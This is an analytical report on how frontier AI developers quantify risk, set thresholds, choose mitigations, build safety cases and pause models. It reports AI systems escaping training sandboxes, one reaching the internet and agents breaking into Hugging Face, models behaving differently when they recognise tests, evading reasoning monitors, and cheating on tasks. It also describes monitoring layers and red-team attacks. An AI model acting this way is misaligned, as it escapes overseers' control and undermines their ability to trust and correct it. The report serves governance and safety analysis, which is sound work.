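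In an invented example with one pathway, criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. With AI, they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, which raises the expected harm to $45 million. The model therefore adds $25 million a year. If the company limits access to approved customers and this cuts exposure to 40% of its original level, the added harm falls to $10 million a year.

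The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected harm with AI | Added harm, public access | Added harm, gated access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45m | $25m | $10m |
| AI does not raise the success rate (still 2%) | $30m | $10m | $4m |
| AI does not raise the number of attempts (still 1,000) | $30m | $10m | $4m |
| Success rate with AI is 4% | $60m | $40m | $16m |
| Each success with AI costs $2m | $90m | $70m | $28m |
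| Success rate without AI was really 3% | $45m | $15m | $6m |
| Gated access carries 0.8 of the exposure | $45m | $25m | $20m |

Extra attempts and a higher success rate would each add $10 million to expected harm alone, but together they would add $25 million, because the extra attempts would also succeed more often. A company that assessed the two effects separately and added the results would underestimate the increase by $5 million.

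The same arithmetic can turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Suppose the company will accept at most $15 million of added harm a year. The model reaches that limit when it raises the success rate to about 3.8% with gated access, or about 2.3% with public access. The company would then need a test result that corresponds to each rate. It would also need a different capability threshold for each kind of release, whereas most of the companies' published thresholds describe only the model.

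### The cyber estimate

Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. They started from a published estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this damage among ten pathways, from stolen passwords to strategic attacks on countries. They also estimated how many extra attempts AI would enable and how often those would succeed.

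| Release | Added harm a year if the baseline is $100bn | If $500bn | If $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2bn | $135.8bn | $271.6bn |
| Public API | $13.6bn | $67.9bn | $135.8bn |
| Public API with safety filters | $7.9bn | $39.3bn | $78.7bn |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06bn | $0.32bn | $0.63bn |
| Internal use only | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn |

They compared these figures with $1 billion, the amount in California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. With public access, expected harm exceeds that amount across the whole range. A company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to get below it in the central case.

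These numbers are much less reliable than they look, because most of the inputs other than the cybercrime total are the researchers' own assumptions, as they acknowledge. They chose the figures for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion, and they have no measurements to support the exposure factors. For attacks on large companies' networks, they used a 60% success rate, which is how often Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack. When they instead multiplied the chances of success at each phase of such an attack, they got 8.4%.

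The estimate also counts only losses from the extra attempts that AI adds. For password phishing, it assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed, each causing $10,000 in losses. AI adds 16 million attempts with a 12% success rate, which gives $19.2 billion. If the original 80 million attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, the formula would give $35.2 billion. Making the same change to all six pathways used by low- and mid-level attackers would raise their combined total from about $68 billion to $164 billion. But the estimate also leaves out any help AI gives defenders, which would reduce the total.

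The conclusion about public access still holds, but mainly because $1 billion is a small amount for a yearly total. It is 0.2% of the assumed baseline, so any tool that made cybercrime slightly more common would cause more harm than that. The legal figure also refers to a single incident, whereas most of the estimated harm comes from many small ones. The estimate is $49.9 billion even for a model that never completed the simulated attack. A company therefore can't use the dollar figures to decide where to set its capability threshold.

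Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold, but they justify it separately. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed compute budget. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The test is a good candidate for a shared threshold because outsiders can run it, but nobody has derived that threshold from an acceptable level of harm.

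### Biology and automated research

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to produce a number. They divided an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring the material, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. The overall chance of success is found by multiplying the chance of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

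This structure limits how much a model can raise the overall chance of success by helping with the easier stages. In an invented example where planning succeeds half the time and formulation once in a hundred tries, perfect advice on planning can at most double the overall chance, while help with formulation could raise it a hundredfold. Alternative routes also raise the chance of success. If two independent ways of acquiring the material each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

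Existing tests mostly cover planning and parts of enhancement, where information is the main obstacle. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole process. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. But Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences between models could be noise.

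Cyber researchers can compare their estimates with records of past attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that biosecurity researchers have almost no records to use. Anterola and colleagues therefore specified that they would need a set of expert estimates for each stage, showing that a model substantially raises the chance of success at acquisition, formulation and delivery. The companies word their thresholds for novices making known weapons fairly similarly, so the main obstacle to a shared threshold is measurement.

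For automated AI research, they abandoned expected harm because faster research could worsen many different risks and has no historical precedent. They instead proposed a limit on the rate of progress, which a company would cross if its models improved at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

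Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, compared with 145 for Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 and well short of five times.

This limit is meant to fit the companies' existing thresholds. Three months at five times the previous pace produces an extra year of progress, as does a year at double the pace, which is Anthropic's threshold. But a company that progressed at double the previous pace for a decade would meet Anthropic's threshold and never reach the proposed limit. The measure is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration or how much harm would follow.

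### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, has developed a more careful way to obtain the inputs. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the steps that must succeed and the resulting damage.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI.
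4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much a model could help.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change for a model with a given benchmark result.
6. Combine the estimates.

In the fifth step, for example, the researchers name a coding task and ask experts to imagine a model that can solve that task but nothing harder. The experts estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware with that model, each giving a best guess and a range. They work alone at first, then discuss and revise their answers. In the sixth step, a computer repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and recalculates the damage. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible results.

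*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and including ransomware attacks on small and large companies. The calculations assumed that attackers had complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities, so they did not include any reduction in risk from protections.

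In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the level without AI. The estimates rose significantly further for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the benchmarks. AI didn't consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. It raised risk through all four factors: more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage.

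Nine human experts provided estimates for one scenario. For the others, language models played the part of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario where both gave estimates, the language models predicted a lower total risk than the humans, with less uncertainty. As the benchmark tasks got harder, this gap grew and the human experts disagreed more with each other. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which are the ones a threshold is meant to identify.

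There is some evidence that expert review catches mistakes. In one test, the researchers gave a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer, and the probabilities were for attacks without AI, which are easier to judge than the effect of a future model.

SaferAI's researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The two benchmarks they used also become outdated quickly. One of them, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and Claude 4.5 solved about 60%. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench because it was so easy that it didn't distinguish between new models.

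### Pathways missing from the sum

The formula adds up only the pathways that someone has listed. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possibilities, far too many to model. For the cyber study, the researchers kept nine scenarios. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past and removed combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.

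That is a sensible way to save effort, but AI may change what is realistic. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them within a month. The paper concludes that an attack's complexity no longer reveals how skilled the attacker is. SaferAI's researchers tried to allow for this, though only for possibilities they had thought of. They looked for novel attacks, and they modelled small and large targets in pairs to see whether AI would let attackers move up to better-defended ones.

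Leaving out a harmful pathway always makes the total too low. Suppose a company will accept $30 million of added harm a year and calculates $25 million from the pathways on its list. If a missing pathway adds $10 million, the true total is $35 million, which is over the limit even though the calculated total is under it. Better estimates for the listed pathways would not reveal the mistake.

Breaking an attack into finer steps can even make omissions more likely. If people are asked whether a government's hackers would get into a network, they can draw on a general sense of how such attacks happen, including routes they could not name. Once the researchers specify the routes, the estimate covers only those. Murray and colleagues accept that specifying routes will inevitably miss some real possibilities.

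Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the ones feeding into it. These can represent connections that Anterola and colleagues' sum ignores, such as stolen passwords leading to a ransomware attack. New evidence about one variable also updates the probabilities of the others. But a Bayesian network also contains only the variables its designers put in.

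Perhaps the most important omission in Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimate is a model that attacks an outside system on its own initiative during a company's tests. All ten pathways involve people using AI to attack someone. For internal use, the researchers considered misuse by employees, security breaches and theft of the model, and set the exposure to almost zero. Their figure of under $0.01 billion for internal use excludes attacks started by the model, so it doesn't show that internal use is safe.

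According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), researchers often develop methods for building scenarios separately from methods for quantifying them. Quantifying scenarios can't make up for weaknesses in how they were built.

### Are invented numbers better than none?

A common objection to estimating risk is that precise figures make guesses look like measurements. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that companies could exploit the uncertainty to produce the estimates they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". A risk threshold increases the temptation, because a company can release its model if the estimate is low enough. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require several outside assessors, each of whom would estimate only one part of the risk.

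Their reply to the difficulty of choosing a limit, that companies already make these decisions implicitly, also applies here. A company that releases a model accepts some increase in the chance of a biological attack. If it refuses to estimate that increase, it is still relying on a guess, but one that is harder to challenge. Murray and colleagues add that people can learn from a numerical prediction that turns out to be wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase cybercrime damage tenfold and the damage stays the same, researchers know the model needs fixing. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

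This is a good reason to publish the estimates, with their ranges and assumptions, but not to let a single figure decide whether to release a model. Because Anterola and colleagues published every input, a reader can find that their total counts only extra attempts, or that the $1 billion comparison is too easy to exceed. A reader could not have checked a company's statement that the risk was "acceptable". The case for publishing is weaker for biological weapons, because there have been too few attacks to show whether an estimate was right. Published estimates can still show where experts disagree about that risk, but they don't help a reader decide which experts to believe.

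## Mitigations and how a company decides they are enough

When a model crosses a threshold, the company must add mitigations and then decide whether they work well enough to go ahead. Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimates depended heavily on the assumption that limiting a model to vetted customers would remove more than 99% of the harm it would add if it were open to the public.

The frameworks mainly rely on three kinds of mitigation. Deployment safeguards make it harder for customers to misuse a model, security measures make it harder to steal, and internal protections limit what the model, or an employee using it, can do inside the company.

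### What each kind should stop

Suppose a customer asks a public chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The model should refuse, because the company has trained it to. If the customer disguises the request as fiction and the model starts to comply, a *classifier*, a separate model that screens conversations for dangerous content, can block the answer. If the customer keeps rewording the request, the company can use account checks to connect the attempts and then ban the account. The company can also offer risky abilities only to people it has vetted. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from its classifiers.

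Developers typically combine several such measures because no single one is reliable, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. A developer that publishes its weights has fewer options, because classifiers and account checks work only while the model runs on the developer's servers.

The same is true if someone steals the weights. Companies often describe their security using a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation, which grades defences by the strongest attacker they should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers who look for easy targets, and level 3 organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 even the operations those states care about most.

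Someone can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. In *adversarial distillation*, they collect many of the model's outputs and train another model on them. As OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains, the second model can learn advanced hacking skills without the original's safeguards. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, so the company has to detect the suspicious pattern of queries.

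Companies need internal protections because a model in training may run code it has written, and a model that employees use may have access to much more than a customer's chatbot does. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Companies try to contain such models by running them in sandboxes, restricting their permissions, monitoring what they do and training them to behave as intended.

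### What the frameworks require, and how firmly

In version 3.4 of its policy, summarised in the table, Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks every developer should do. "ASL-3" refers to the protections Anthropic switched on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which include classifiers, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security measures.

| Threshold | What Anthropic says it will do | What it recommends that every developer show |
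|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Maintain its ASL-3 protections or improve on them. | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. |
| Novel biological and chemical weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses of its models, identify the most worrying pathways and advise policymakers on them. | The same for well-resourced teams, which probably requires security around RAND level 4. |
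| Misalignment | Describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in public reports. | Models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. |
| Automated AI research | Complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical AI development work, test its models' alignment, and improve its own search for jailbreaks. | Neither users backed by leading states, nor insiders up to the chief executive, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe. This probably requires security around RAND level 4. |

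Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and misalignment, but does not guarantee it. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons. For automated AI research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is widest for automated AI research. Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It recommends security that would stop most state hackers, but it promises only to complete research projects on how to achieve very strong security. Completing them would not by itself prevent a state from stealing the model weights.

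Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI can deploy a model with a High capability only after it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a Critical capability, it must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. But the framework doesn't define how low a risk must be to count as sufficiently minimized.

The rules also allow OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both make some of their protections depend on what competitors do, but OpenAI sets a rule with exceptions, while Anthropic makes a recommendation and commits to following it only in certain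 situations.

Google DeepMind makes firmer commitments about deployment than about security. Under version 3.0 of its framework, it makes a model that has reached a misuse threshold generally available only after an internal governance body has approved the argument that the model is safe. It also requires this review for large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI research thresholds. For security, it recommends RAND level 2 for the weapons and cyber thresholds, and levels 3 and 4 for the two AI research thresholds. Like Anthropic, it believes fully automated AI research calls for about level 4 but does not firmly commit to reaching it.

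### From fixed safeguards to goals and reports

Anthropic's framework used to require specific controls at each AI Safety Level, and Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model that needed them until they were in place. It loosened these requirements in stages. In October 2024 it replaced many specific measures with descriptions of what the safeguards had to achieve. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than a theft.

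Anthropic went much further in version 3.0, from February 2026. It stopped defining fixed safeguards for future models and dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. It replaced these with the split between plans and recommendations, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports.

One of Anthropic's two main reasons for the change was a collective action problem. Its previous policy required it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

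Anthropic's other reason was that lists of controls were too rigid. Nobody could say in detail which measures a much more capable model would need, so it preferred to specify what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover.

I think these reasons support different changes.

The rigidity of lists is a good reason to replace them with a required safety argument, but Anthropic could have committed to making that argument itself. Only the competition problem explains why it mostly recommends the safety argument instead. Neither rigidity nor competition explains why Anthropic removed some risk domains, a change Williams and Freund noted in their assessment for the research centre GovAI.

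The Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will openly grade itself on, rather than hard commitments. This lets it aim for things it may not achieve, which a company would have reason to avoid if it had to keep every promise. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. If it misses a goal, the main consequence is that it must discuss the failure in its next Risk Report.

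The Risk Reports are a more substantial change. Every three to six months, Anthropic must describe the threats it considers, the evidence about each model, the mitigations in place and how well they work. It must then assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also report any noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous report.

Each report must also give Anthropic's criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess. This partly explains how the company draws up its list of dangers. But the policy doesn't require any particular procedure for finding dangers, so Anthropic could explain its criteria clearly and still miss one that nobody had suggested.

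Anthropic must arrange an outside review if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the conclusions. It must also arrange a review, which may stay private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its comments must cover the quality of the reasoning and whether the redactions are reasonable. METR's review of the August 2026 report showed why outside review is useful, since it revealed how close Anthropic was to the automated research threshold.

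### Checklists, attacks and judgement

Checking mitigations against a list is the easiest way to decide whether they are enough, but a company can have everything on the list and still be unsafe. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company has a classifier, requires two people to approve access to the weights and keeps logs, even if the classifier is easy to fool.

Red-teaming tests a safeguard by having people or programs attack it to find its weaknesses. For example, OpenAI tested whether attackers could extract a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable for distillation. On average, attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% against the newer safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra.

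That is a large improvement, but whether 0.2% is low enough depends on what the attacker needs. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). A single success would be of little use for distillation, which takes many examples, but could be disastrous if the attacker wanted one set of weapon instructions. The company would therefore also need to show that it would notice and ban the attacker long before the thousandth attempt. The test was also internal and automated, so it doesn't show how well human attackers with other methods would do.

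It is even harder to test whether a model will behave well of its own accord. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter, and that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Tests can therefore overstate or understate misbehaviour. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it didn't accurately measure how often they misbehaved.

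No single test can show that a model's safeguards are enough, so someone has to judge the remaining risk. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, adds that the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattack and loss of control.

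This kind of judgement can take account of evidence that a checklist would miss, but outsiders find it hard to check. In a system card quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to its November 2026 models. Readers can learn from this how the safeguards compare with earlier ones, but not whether they are strong enough for a model at the Critical cyber level.

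### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It makes the judgement easier to check because the company must write down each step. A much simplified case for a public chatbot might look like this:

- **Claim:** The chatbot does not significantly raise a novice's chance of making a known biological weapon.
- **Argument:** A novice would need detailed help at several stages. The safeguards block nearly all such help, and the company bans people who keep trying before they have collected enough of it.
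- **Evidence:** Trials with novices show where they get stuck, red-team results show how often the safeguards fail, and exercises with test accounts show how quickly staff respond.

A reviewer can now object to a particular step. If the red team wrote only in English, for example, its results don't show that the safeguards work in other languages. If staff took a week to ban the test accounts, a novice might have gotten enough help by then.

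The example also doesn't mention theft of the weights. A thief could remove the safeguards, and the claim would then be false even if all the listed evidence were accurate. A reviewer might notice the omission, since theft is a well-known danger. But the format itself doesn't produce a complete list of the ways a claim could fail, so a safety case still needs some method of finding them.

### OpenAI's proposal and what is now in force

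OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. It called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

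The proposal moves the decision earlier. A company that waits until release to argue that a model is safe has already run it for a long time, often with access to tools. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not internal or external deployment.

The guidelines have three parts:

- **Alignment training:** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, and track how often it recognises that it is in a test.
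- **Containment:** They should use versions of the model from earlier in its training to attack their own sandboxes and find the weak points.
- **Monitoring:** They should watch for unauthorised actions as they happen, and store records where a model cannot alter them.

These measures are sensible, but on their own they are closer to a checklist than a safety case. A developer would still need to explain why the measures make a particular training run safe enough, and what result would show that they don't.

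OpenAI's post of 18 November describes a safety-case process as part of its current practice. The company now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and holds a safety review between stages. It no longer connects its frontier training environments to the live internet. OpenAI says these measures slow its releases but make it more confident about proceeding. An outsider would need to read the safety cases to judge how much they have progressed since seven weeks earlier, when they were still an aspiration.

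The post groups OpenAI's protections into four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous activity, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing the model. Once employees start using the model, they give it wider access, so the company relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring.

An incident in September 2026 shows why OpenAI wants more than one layer of safeguards. A model in training exploited a configuration error to get past its sandbox and reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

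The failure rates of layered safeguards can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. If a sandbox fails once in 100 escape attempts and monitoring misses one escape in ten, independent failures would produce one unnoticed escape in 1,000 attempts. But a model clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be better than average at avoiding notice, which would make unnoticed escapes more common. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

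### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that need little compute and inspect a model's internal activity. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI reviewers, which can alert a person. OpenAI expanded the system after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Before that, it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor all training runs that used tools.

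OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. This target measures how quickly OpenAI escalates problems it has detected and offers no assurance about activity that the detectors miss.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors (running a model, as opposed to updating it), although the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. That is a considerable expense for a company competing for chips, and under pressure it could save money by monitoring less. A framework that requires only "monitoring" would allow this, but a safety case could prevent it by specifying how much activity the company had to monitor and what share of problems the system had to catch.

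### Who checks the argument

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess parts of its safety work: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the assessments would complement its safety cases. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo will examine over four months:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
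- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

A safety case needs specific claims like these, because evidence could show any of them to be false. The last claim matters to the other three because a lack of observed subversion would prove much less if a model could hide its reasoning.

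How well Apollo can test the claims depends on its access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Talking to employees, she said, helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to employees not already on the approved list.

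Von Arx's objection is strongest where the safety case leaves something out. Assessors can test a listed claim with the documents and models that OpenAI gives them, but an employee may know about a problem that nobody thought to list. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

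## Emergency procedures: who can stop a model, when and how fast

A company that cannot show that its safeguards are enough is supposed to stop. People call this a "pause", but the word covers four different actions:

- The company does not start a training run. The more capable model never exists, so nobody can steal or misuse it.
- The company halts a run that is under way. The model stops acting in its training environment, but the partly trained weights still exist and need protection.
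- The company withholds a release. Customers cannot misuse the model, but employees may carry on using it.
- The company withdraws a model that people already use. This disrupts their work, and it is impossible if the company has published the weights.

A promise to pause deployment therefore does nothing about a model that is running code inside the company.

### What the frameworks promise

| Framework | What triggers a stop | Who decides | When work can resume |
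|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A model past the automated research threshold, if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | When Anthropic has a strong safety argument, has matched its competitors' protections or has lost its lead, depending on the case |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | For deployment, a High capability without sufficient safeguards. For development, a Critical one. | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | When safeguards sufficiently minimize the risks |
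| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | For general release, a model past a misuse threshold without an approved safety argument. No firm commitment to halt training. | An internal governance body | When that body approves the argument |
| Microsoft (2025) | A risk in development or deployment that it cannot sufficiently mitigate | For deployment, the executives responsible for AI governance | When mitigations have improved enough to meet the risk |

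The frameworks mostly refer to "development" and "deployment", so they don't distinguish between declining to start a training run and halting one. Anthropic's framework has no separate procedure for withdrawing a model. OpenAI's rule against deploying a model before minimizing its risks would logically require the company to withdraw one it had released by mistake. But withdrawing a model raises questions that releasing one does not, such as who warns the hospitals or banks that have built it into their systems. None of the four frameworks sets a deadline, in minutes or hours, for stopping a model.

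The frameworks are clearer about who can approve a model than about who can stop one. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must promptly report their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Those two bodies can withhold approval in the marginal-risk cases, but the policy does not explicitly give either the power to order a stop.

OpenAI's board has more explicit power over releases. Its Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch over safety concerns (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, September 2024). For earlier stages, OpenAI says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. This fits a wider pattern. Researchers who applied hazard analysis to AI companies found that the companies assign authority to expand a model's use more clearly than authority to restrict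 it.

The frameworks' disclosure provisions mostly cover risks rather than decisions to stop work. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities if a model that has passed one of the company's thresholds poses a material and unmitigated risk to public safety. Anthropic's policy does not require it to announce that it has stopped or resumed work, although some laws now require companies to report certain incidents.

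### Anthropic's conditional pause

In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced its general commitment to pause with commitments that depend on what competitors do. An appendix to version 3.4 describes three scenarios and calls a model "highly capable" if it is past the automated research threshold.

- *Anthropic in the lead.* Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
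- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until, as far as it can tell, it matches or exceeds their overall reduction in risk.
- *General upleveling.* A competitor has adopted a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

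The commitments to delay therefore apply if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all the leading developers are careful, but not in a close race with one careless competitor, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy.

The second scenario fails if Anthropic lacks strong evidence that even one close competitor is careful. Suppose five competitors are close and Anthropic has a 70% chance, for each, of getting that evidence. If these chances are independent, the chance of getting it for all five is only 17% (0.7⁵). The appendix could soon matter, because Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold.

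Williams and Freund describe another reason for the change besides the competition problem. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very costly protections or pause.

They also point out that the old commitment was always weaker than it sounded. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, Anthropic could lower its own protections, and would then make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

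Williams and Freund object mainly that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high but justifies deployment anyway would not get the same reaction. They add that if Anthropic believes the problem is collective, it should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have made easy commitments that don't depend on anyone else, such as requiring board approval to deploy models above a certain capability level.

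On balance, they still think the change was better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would have broken. They had already doubted that it would ever pause.

Honesty is a good reason to make the condition prominent, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if competitors lacked similar ones, but now it starts from weaker protections and must strengthen them only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. This matters because Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Not knowing what competitors were doing used to be a reason to keep the stronger protections, but now it means that the commitment to delay does not apply.

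Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still choose to pause, and its current policy says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover.

### The stops of 2026

OpenAI took all four kinds of action in 2026. In July, it switched off one of its most capable models, which had repeatedly got past its restrictions, and restored it after a fix, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug*.

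OpenAI imposed a much broader stop after the breach of Hugging Face that month. It immediately paused its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs about how the models behaved.

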